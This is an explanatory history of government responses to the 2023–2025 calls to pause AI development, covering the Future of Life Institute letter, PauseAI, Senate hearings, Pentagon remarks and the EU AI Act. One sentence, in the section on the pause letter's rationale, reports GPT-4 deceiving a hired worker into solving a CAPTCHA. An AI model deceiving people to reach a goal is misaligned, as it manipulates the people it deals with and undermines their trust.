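# How governments answered calls for an AI development pause, 2023 to 2025

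## What governments were asked to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the stop if the companies did not. Other groups made requests over the next two and a half years, some milder and some much stricter. No national government halted AI development in response. Members of Congress and Pentagon officials answered that China would not stop. The Biden White House and the European Union set out to regulate AI while development continued, and the British government wanted to study the risk before legislating.

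Officials were responding to several different requests, and a good objection to one may not apply to another. For example, the fear of losing a technological lead is a stronger reason to reject an indefinite pause than a six-month one.

A company trains a model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, by using specialised chips to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The company may then deploy the model, which means letting people use it. When it came out, GPT-4 was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Training takes an enormous number of calculations, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A rule that applies only above some number of FLOP has a compute threshold. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting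 it, whereas nobody knows quite what a model will be able to do until it exists. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, has a compute threshold that limits it to developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual work, underlies much of the argument. A "timeline" is a belief about how soon AGI will arrive, and a short timeline means within a few years.

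### The terms of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, the number had reached 27,565. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, advised the Institute's staff on the text and signed it. Three people who listed DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as their employer also signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

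The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Companies needed a way to check that others had paused, because a company that stopped while a rival secretly continued would only have fallen behind. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

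The proposed pause would have allowed work at or below the level of GPT-4 to continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, adds that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". The laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and by the signatories' own account nobody yet understood these models well enough to meet it.

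The letter also contained a second list, which drew less attention. In parallel with the pause, the signatories wanted:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

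A government could do all of this without stopping any training runs, so an official could accept much of the letter but decline its opening request for a pause.

The signatories considered a pause urgent because, they said, AI capabilities were growing faster than the means to control them. They described companies racing, without adequate planning, to build systems that no one, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". A company could not easily stop on its own. The Institute's staff believed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, which a joint commitment would relieve. The staff offered no evidence of what the laboratories privately wanted. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of the computation used for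 them, and the signatories argued that this point had come.

Short timelines strengthened this argument. The Institute's staff said they assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, though they acknowledged they might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, they pointed to dangers already visible. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA. These examples make a decent case for regulation but a weaker one for stopping training that spring.

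### What the letter left open

The largest gap was the lack of a definition for "more powerful than GPT-4". In their own list of questions and answers, the Institute's staff wrote that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but they gave no number. Elsewhere in the same answers they wrote of models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different test, since a model can have more parameters than another and still perform worse. An official who wanted to draft a moratorium in April 2023 would have had to invent the definition, and would have found no inspector named and no legal power under which to act.

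It was also unclear what would happen after six months. The staff conceded that the governance measures "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would channel the political will for them. They also had to answer the argument that a country that pauses loses economic or military ground to those that do not. Part of their reply was that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That covers only the minimum pause, though the letter asked for *at least* six months and the staff expected the governance measures to take longer. They also replied that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. This argument applies to a pause of any length, but it persuades only people who already accept the disputed claim that such systems are dangerous.

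The Institute's staff cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is a fair example of researchers stopping work and restarting it under supervision, but a weaker guide to what a state should do about companies in a commercial race. The letter's footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics, which are poor examples of a six-month pause.

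### The requests that followed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, with Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. According to the preamble on the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to "open up discussion" of risks that people found hard to voice. The signatories did not ask for a pause, so a government could agree with the statement and still approve new data centres.

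PauseAI went much further and asked for a pause with no end date. Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group in Utrecht that same month, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In the notice for that protest, on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared".

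By October 2024, PauseAI had proposed a treaty for all UN member states and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would have to approve both large training runs and deployments (PauseAI, 2024). The group also defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which had been left undefined in 2023, as having more than 10^12 parameters, taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seeming likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The proposal is not wholly consistent, because the agency's approval would be required from a size of, for example, one billion parameters, a thousand times lower. To check compliance, PauseAI listed chip tracking, inspections of data centres and chip factories, energy monitoring and incentives for whistleblowers. It argued that global oversight was possible because the chip supply chain is concentrated.

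PauseAI says individual countries, above all the United States, "can and should" act at once, but it accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long if others carry on. It therefore calls for a treaty. The group also recognized that any fixed threshold would become outdated, because better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the cost of training. So it suggested that governments consider limits on publishing training methods and on progress in chips, which is a much bigger undertaking than asking a few companies to wait until the autumn.

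Two papers proposed terms for a treaty. In Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would agree to develop nothing above a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power and to regulate AI under a separate "Danger Threshold". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a softer, conditional treaty, in which auditors examine models above a compute threshold and a network of AI safety institutes may pause development if they find the risk unacceptable. A company could therefore keep training until someone found danger, whereas PauseAI's plan would forbid training until someone had guaranteed safety.

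On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg Government covered that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement's signatories, who include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it. The Institute's press release, which its website now carries under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and cites leading experts who believe it is less than ten years away.

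The target had therefore moved from the next model to a kind of system that nobody had yet built. Signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording supports something between the two, a prohibition that could be lifted. It doesn't specify who would certify the consensus or which training runs would count as developing superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed slowing the work enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

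### What each kind of stop would have forbidden in 2023

A dated pause ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Suppose that OpenAI had planned in the spring of 2023 to train a successor to GPT-4. Under a six-month pause from 22 March, the company could have kept selling GPT-4 but could not have started training the successor until 22 September.

A conditional halt ends when a stated safety condition is met. The one PauseAI proposed would still have forbidden the same training run in October 2023, and in every later month until the world was "sufficiently prepared".

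The Institute's staff noted that, in the week of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Such an order would have stopped deployment of the successor to the public but left OpenAI free to train it and use it internally. This would satisfy people worried about fraud or bad advice to consumers, but do little for those who fear losing control of the model inside the laboratory.

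None of these campaigns explicitly asked for a permanent ban, which would have forbidden the successor even if researchers later proved it safe. PauseAI came closest, saying that the problem of aligning AI with human intentions may be unsolvable and that "in that case, we should never allow training of such systems". Yet the March 2026 charter of PauseAI Global (2026) states, "We are not asking for AI development to stop permanently." Both positions can be sincere, but a halt whose condition nobody can meet is a permanent ban in practice. An official's view of the demand will therefore depend a good deal on whether they think the condition can be met.

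### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 members of the US Congress used the same terms for nearly the opposite proposal, a moratorium on regulating AI. Such a moratorium stops governments from making or enforcing AI laws but does not restrict AI development. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senate rules keep most non-budgetary policy out of such bills, so senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money. They also renamed it a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog that reported both changes.

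Accounts differed on how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) described a new $500 million fund that states regulating AI could not tap, while in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell put the sum at $42 billion. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed. At 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Marsha Blackburn's amendment striking the ban, with only Thom Tillis against.

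The vote does not measure support for halting AI. Cantwell's examples of what states should remain free to police were robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, all existing uses of AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to override state laws, but a year later Congress had still not passed a statute to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

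The main requests about AI development itself, in order of date:

| Date | Who asked | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| 23 May 2023 | PauseAI | AI development | Until "sufficiently prepared" |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Nothing | Not applicable |
| November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Development above a treaty limit on computing power | No date in the main obligation |
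| 9 October 2024 | PauseAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or GPT-4's abilities | Until safety is guaranteed and control is democratic |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Until scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

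## China would not stop: the answer in Congress and the Pentagon

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, the top Republican on the Senate's AI caucus, answered the pause letter on 29 March 2023, the day it made the news. He told Fox News that the United States would be restricting itself for six months while China carried on, unless the Chinese Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing". He thought this could leave the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage" and so threaten its national security. Over the next two months, senators of both parties and senior Pentagon officials gave much the same answer, usually with fewer qualifications.

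Rounds called the signatories "really bright people" and wanted to hear why they were asking now and what they hoped to accomplish in six months. He had noticed that they would let companies keep improving existing systems. Evidence of a Chinese pause would have met his main objection. He did not explain how a six-month pause could mean losing as much as a year. Perhaps he expected the pause to overrun, or thought that laboratories would be slow to restart.

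Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Fox News that a halt would not stop adversaries or "unscrupulous actors seeking economic gain". Two senators were friendlier to the signatories, though neither endorsed the six-month pause. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, said "we should be cautious", and JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, was inclined to agree with people like Musk or Wozniak who urged caution, because they knew the industry.

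### The Armed Services hearing of 19 April

Three weeks later Rounds put the question to expert witnesses at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, transcribed in *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023). Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia had called the hearing to discuss how AI could improve the work of the Department of Defense, so the pause was a side issue.

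Rounds described the letter as a call for "a pause in AI development", which is broader than the signatories had asked for. He said that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead", and that AI would be the determining factor in all future competition between great powers. He asked the witnesses whether anyone could expect other countries to take a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and its competitors continued while Congress considered policy.

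Jason Matheny answered first. He was president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs three research centres for the Department of Defense. He said a verifiable international agreement to pause would be very difficult to broker, even "close to impossible", but he did not predict that China would refuse. He was also unsure how the United States would use the time, and he preferred to slow China down. The US government had restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022 and later restricted exports of the equipment for making them. Matheny thought these controls could at least delay China's access to high-performance computing.

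Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from having ceded the advantage to the adversary. He also worried that if Chinese systems became the world's standard, people elsewhere would be using models with China's political constraints built in. China had already said that generative models "must display socialist characteristics" and must not enable the overthrow of the state.

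Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the cybersecurity firm Shift5, called a pause "impracticable". He said adversaries would keep developing AI while the United States gave up its leadership on ethics and norms and fell behind in cybersecurity and military applications. He added that a pause would "enfeeble industry", which he said was working rapidly to keep the country in the lead.

Rounds then cited the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which, he said, loitering munitions had chosen targets without a human order. All three witnesses agreed that dozens of countries had already put some AI into their weapons. Such weapons are a real concern but a poor argument against the pause letter, because those munitions were in use more than two years before GPT-4 came out and a halt to training larger models would not have affected them.

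Palantir and Shift5 both had a commercial interest in whether AI development continued. A government persuaded that AI was too dangerous to develop further might have bought less from either company. Palantir's Sankar told the subcommittee that an industry of commercial suppliers was ready to support the military, and that the country should spend at least 5 per cent of "our budget" on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". Shift5's Lospinoso said that the department could not secure its weapons systems without AI, and that both old and new weapons programmes needed funding to become "AI ready". Their commercial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong. Matheny, who had no product to sell, also rejected a pause, but nobody on the panel had come to argue for one.

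Matheny himself made the best argument for a pause at the hearing. When Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, Matheny said he feared the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences. He thought this would most likely happen with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. "I think the strongest argument for a pause", he said, was that American laboratories needed to "get their cybersecurity together" so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models.

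The transcript records "technical problems" at this point, and Manchin then moved on to data management. No senator returned to the remark, but Defense Daily reported it as a caveat to Matheny's earlier answer, and RAND included it in its short published extract from Matheny (2023), *Artificial Intelligence*. Later in the hearing, Schmitt said, "There is not going to be a pause." In his view, the country had a tiger by the tail and could only choose whether to lead.

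Matheny still wanted substantial regulation. In his written testimony, he did not mention a pause but asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to make companies report large AI projects. He suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips for a computing cluster, 10^27 bit operations for a training run (a bit operation is a smaller unit than a FLOP) and 100 billion parameters for a finished model. In person, he also called for a licensing regime. Manchin asked all three witnesses to send recommendations for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Fox News reported that week that Washington had largely ignored the idea of a pause, and that the senators and witnesses were more interested in regulating AI than in halting research.

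### The Pentagon takes up the argument

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a technology conference in Baltimore on 3 May that he did not favour a six-month pause, "because if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Craig Martell, the department's first chief digital and AI officer, said at the same event that after a six-month stop "we're going to lose that leadership". Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reported that Sherman also suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible.

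Three weeks later, at an intelligence conference in St. Louis, Sherman again addressed the people who advocated "taking a knee for six months". C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) quotes his reply: "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community."

But the signatories had addressed the laboratories that train frontier models, and Sherman was answering for his own department. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said the US military had a "tenuous" advantage over China in AI. MeriTalk reported his view that this advantage would shrink if the leading companies halted development. If he was right, a pause by those companies could weaken the armed forces even if the Pentagon was not ordered to pause.

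### The Judiciary hearing of 16 May

The fullest exchange took place before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May, and the official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The witnesses were Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. Most of the almost three-hour hearing was about how to regulate AI, and several senators wanted a new agency to do it. The pause came up only near the end.

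Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, began by listing the harms he had heard about: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. He then said that about 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium "on any further AI development", and asked whether they were right.

Marcus corrected him, saying the signatories had asked to stop only "systems like GPT-5" and supported more research on making AI trustworthy and safe. When Hawley asked whether he endorsed the six-month moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He now wanted a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases, meaning evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to release. He worried about companies releasing systems to, say, 100 million people without external review. As for GPT-5,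 he said, "I don't know that we need to pause that particular project".

This was a large retreat, since it would have let OpenAI train GPT-5 at once and wait only to release it widely.

Altman thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said the important things were audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. "If we pause for 6 months, then I'm not really sure what ..." he said, and asked whether the companies would pause for another six. He wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used for GPT-4 rather than have "a calendar-clock pause". He did expect that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop. When Hawley pressed him on this, Altman said that OpenAI had so far seen no reason not to train its next model.

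Altman accepted that there could be grounds to halt training, but he wanted a finding about a model to trigger the halt. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause first, with safety protocols to follow. Under Altman's alternative, a company could continue until somebody found a reason to stop, and on 16 May most of the people looking for such a reason worked for the company.

Altman also disclosed that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, the minimum pause that the signatories had proposed. Such a pause would still have bound OpenAI's competitors and prevented OpenAI from changing its mind. But it would apparently have delayed the company less than officials feared, which matters a good deal for the argument about China. No senator asked Altman about this.

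Montgomery wanted to use the time to "prioritize ethics and responsible technology as opposed to pausing development". Hawley replied that a pause might help people write safety standards. "I'm not sure how practical it is to pause", Montgomery said, but she agreed that safety protocols should have priority. Responding to the word "practical", Hawley proposed letting people sue AI companies in federal court. He did not say whether he favoured a pause.

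Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, then said that "the world won't wait". He argued that scientists elsewhere would not pause, that adversaries were moving ahead, and that "sticking our head in the sand is not the answer". He wanted safeguards and protections, but said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign".

Marcus replied that he was not arguing for any sort of pause. He only wanted to distinguish research, which he said the country needed to keep pace with foreign rivals, from deployment on a massive scale. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was blunter than Blumenthal, saying "There will be no pause". He said that no enforcement body existed to impose one and that "Nobody's pausing." Marcus agreed that a pause was not realistic. He said he had signed the letter to call attention to how serious the problems were and to shift effort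 towards trustworthy AI.

By the end of the exchange, the only signatory in the room had given up the letter's central request. Blumenthal had placed a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute in the hearing record, but no witness defended a halt to training.

### The argument, premise by premise

Officials mostly gave the competitiveness argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

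1. If American laboratories paused, China and perhaps other rivals would continue.
2. By continuing, the rivals would narrow the American lead or overtake it.
3. This would damage the security of the United States.
4. The damage would outweigh any safety that the pause bought.

Anyone who accepts all four should oppose the pause. The argument doesn't require certainty about Chinese behaviour. Let *p* be the probability that China continues, *L* the damage to American security if it does, and *S* the expected safety benefit of the pause. The pause does more expected harm than good whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *S*. Someone who believes, as Rounds did, that AI will decide all future competition between great powers will put *L* so high that even a modest chance of Chinese cheating is enough reason to oppose the pause. *S* also shrinks if China continues, because Chinese systems could be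 dangerous too. This is a serious argument, and its strength depends on the values of *p*, *L* and *S*, which no official supplied.

The claim that China would continue was plausible, but the hearings contained little evidence for it. Matheny noted that China's national strategy aimed to make the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. That is evidence of ambition, but it does not show how Beijing would have responded to an offer of a joint pause, and nobody at either hearing quoted a Chinese official on the subject. Sankar's example of the rules on "socialist characteristics" slightly weakens the claim, because it suggests that Beijing was willing to constrain its own developers for political reasons. Senators may have known more than they could say. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, mentioned that classified briefings on AI had "abounded".

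Supporters of the letter could easily answer this. The signatories wanted every key actor to pause, so an American pause would not have met their terms if China kept training. Rounds's demand for evidence from China was close to the signatories' own. Much of what officials said in April and May was therefore an objection to a unilateral pause, which was not the letter's main request.

This reply only partly succeeds, because the letter's fallback was a moratorium imposed by governments. An American law would bind only American laboratories, and the signatories did not tell governments to wait until other countries were ready. An official who took the fallback seriously could fairly ask whether the signatories wanted the United States to act alone or negotiate with Beijing.

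How much ground China would have gained during a six-month pause depends heavily on the size of the American lead, and estimates of that lead differed. Lospinoso reminded the Senate Armed Services Committee of a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends continued. On that estimate, a pause lasting a twentieth of a decade would have used up part of the lead without ending it. Nakasone and Sankar thought the lead was thinner. Sankar called it "nascent" and said that breakthroughs were arriving every two days. The senators did not try to settle which estimate was right.

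Matheny's worry about theft shows that someone could care about competition with China and still see a reason to pause. If an adversary can steal a finished model, each American advance may soon become the adversary's as well, and training faster does little to widen the gap. A halt until the laboratories had secured their models could then protect the American lead, and inspectors could test that condition more easily than "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The argument has limits, because a thief who copies a model does not acquire the engineers and chips needed to build the next one, and Matheny's own remedy was to put cybersecurity requirements into government contracts.

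A short pause also looks less harmful to the military given the witnesses' other testimony. Sankar complained that the department could not use any of the leading large language models on its secret or top-secret networks. Lospinoso said that most major weapons systems were not ready for AI at all. If so, the armed forces' immediate problem was adopting existing models, which they could still have done during the six-month pause the signatories proposed. Nakasone could reply that the harm would come later, when the next generation of models reached the military half a year late. That concern is reasonable but less urgent than Sherman's remarks suggest.

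The officials' case was least developed where it compared danger with safety. They described the disadvantages of pausing at some length but said little about what a pause might prevent. The main exception was the complaint, which Sankar, Matheny and Altman all made in some form, that nobody knew what to do with six months. This is a good criticism of the letter, but it fits awkwardly with the fear of losing the lead in the same six months. Both could be true if Chinese engineers would have made better use of the time than American safety researchers, but someone needed to argue for that.

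Continuing AI development also posed a security risk. Matheny feared that people would use American models, or models built with American chips, to make weapons. That danger grows as American models become more capable, even if China never catches up. A full comparison would have weighed it against the danger of a Chinese lead, but Rounds asked about the impact of slowing down and not the impact of continuing.

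### Would China refuse, or could nobody check?

Officials tended to conflate the claim that rivals would not agree to a pause with the claim that nobody could enforce one if they did. Blumenthal's "the world won't wait" is an example of the first, and Booker's remark about the missing enforcement body is an example of the second. Matheny's answer to Rounds was almost entirely about enforcement, while Rounds and Lospinoso made both claims.

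The two claims need different evidence and suggest different remedies. If China's leaders were determined to continue, better inspection would be useless, because they would never accept the inspectors. The United States would have to change their incentives or decide whether pausing alone was worthwhile. If China's leaders were willing to stop but Washington could not trust them, the obstacle was technical, and governments could fund work on it. Matheny made a proposal of this kind in his written testimony, urging the Pentagon to invest in controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without security safeguards. He offered this as a "moonshot", so it could not have supported a pause in the spring of 2023, but such controls might one day also help to police one.

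Booker's objection is also much stronger abroad than at home. The United States had no body that could enforce a pause, but he was speaking in the legislature that could create one. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools, and Altman had agreed. Altman also said the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was a compute threshold. An agency with those powers could have stopped an American training run by withholding a licence, though it might have done so badly. Hawley expected the industry to capture any such agency, and Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" one that lacked money and scientific expertise. But these are objections to regulation in general, which Blumenthal supported.

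Graham told Altman that without doing something about "the China part of it" they would never quite get this right. Altman had already given the Senate Judiciary Committee a partial answer. He thought the United States could use the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive processors and its power over the companies to set standards that other countries would need to join. He admitted that this sounded impractical but believed it was "actually workable". Booker and Blumenthal did not return to his proposal when they dismissed the pause.

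Altman was talking about safety standards, which would let development continue, but he still worried about competition. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first example was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". An official can use the competitiveness argument against almost any rule that slows a company down. Blumenthal used it only against a complete halt, and wanted Congress to write rules for companies that kept developing AI.

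## Regulate while development continues: the Biden White House and the European Union

The Biden White House and the members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act took much the same position as Blumenthal. They accepted more of the pause letter than most of the senators and Pentagon officials had, agreeing that the risks were serious and that governments needed to act. But they wanted to speed up regulation rather than slow down AI development.

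Taken together, these officials' statements and actions make a strong case for regulating without a pause. A pause would improve safety only through the work that the signatories wanted done during it, such as testing models, tracking computing power and writing rules. Companies and governments can do all of that while training continues. If they do it well, no pause is needed; otherwise, the dangers would remain when a pause ended. Continuing development also brings the public the benefits of AI sooner. The case assumes that the rules will be in force before somebody trains a model dangerous enough to need them.

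### The first answers from Washington

Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about the letter at a conference on 29 March 2023. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* reported that she said there was a lot of talk about pulling the plug, but "I'm not sure there is a single plug".

That is a fair description of AI as a whole, which many companies and researchers were building or using. It is a weaker objection to the letter, which concerned only the few companies able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4.

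The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that the signatories wanted the administration to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. According to the White House transcript, she replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already dealt directly with a number of the letter's challenges. The Blueprint, which Prabhakar's office had published in October 2022, sets out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. It is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking any law.

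Jean-Pierre added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the federal approach to AI, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. Doocy then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium and had warned that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die". Reporters and Jean-Pierre laughed, and she thanked Doocy for "the drama". She said the administration had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns, but she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. The National Security Council had no comment more than 24 hours after Fox News asked it about a moratorium.

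The press secretary was speaking within a day or so of the letter making the news, too soon to be fairly expected to have a finished policy. Chris Meserole, who ran the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, defended the same position more fully in TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*. He thought the signatories were wrong to assume that AI needed a fundamentally new system of governance. He said governments should "upgrade the legislative and regulatory efforts already underway", and he counted the Blueprint and the EU's AI Act among these.

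Much of that earlier work, however, concerned particular uses of AI. The same article mentioned laws in New York, Maryland and Illinois on automated hiring decisions, and described the AI Act as sorting systems by risk and placing legal requirements on the riskier ones, such as software for ranking job applicants. A rule about hiring software applies when an employer uses a model to rank applicants, not when a laboratory trains the model, the activity that worried the signatories. An upgrade would have had to cover training as well, as the people drafting the AI Act soon admitted.

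### Twelve members of the European Parliament

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament published their own open letter. The first to sign were Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. The others also had formal roles in the negotiations, and the twelve came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They could therefore write their requests into the Parliament's draft of the law.

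The twelve wrote that AI was progressing faster and less predictably than policymakers had expected, and that this had led them "to pause and reflect on our work". They shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with its "core message" that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This summary replaced the letter's request for a halt with something that hardly any politician would oppose. They mentioned the six-month moratorium but did not explain why they would not support it.

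They also disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but did not say which. They may have meant its warning about nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace us. If so, the disagreement matters because someone who finds that prospect far-fetched has much less reason to stop training and can reasonably be content with rules on safety and transparency.

The most useful part of their letter was the admission that the AI Act had a gap. The Act was written for specific high-risk uses, but a general-purpose model can be adapted to many of them. The twelve promised a set of rules for foundation models (large models that other products build on). They wanted these rules to cover development as well as deployment, which went further than the White House did that spring.

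Second, they asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit and agree on principles for the "development, control, and deployment" of very powerful AI. By July the White House was instead supporting a summit on AI safety that Britain would host.

The twelve came closest to asking for a slowdown when they addressed other governments. They wanted democratic countries to consider both oversight of very powerful AI and support for its development. They also invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to "exercise restraint and responsibility", but offered them nothing in return. The Chinese government had little apparent reason to hold back while democracies were discussing how to support their own developers.

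Their reasoning otherwise resembled that of the pause letter. Both groups saw a widening gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to steer it. The twelve chose to narrow it by speeding up the rules rather than slowing the technology. But they wrote that they "still have some negotiations to do". Until the law was in force, they could only urge the laboratories to make their models safer, talk more openly with regulators and keep control of what they were building.

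The EU's AI Act became binding law, while the Biden White House began with voluntary pledges from AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites the Act as an example of mandatory regulation, in contrast to the codes and pledges that made up much of global AI policy.

### The meeting of 4 May

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped by the meeting. The White House (2023) lists three main subjects: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate their safety, and their security against attack. The two sides agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives promised to keep talking to the administration.

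The companies at the meeting included the makers of GPT-4 and some of its main rivals. Their chief executives could have arranged much of the pause among themselves. The administration could have asked them to, but the official account includes no such request.

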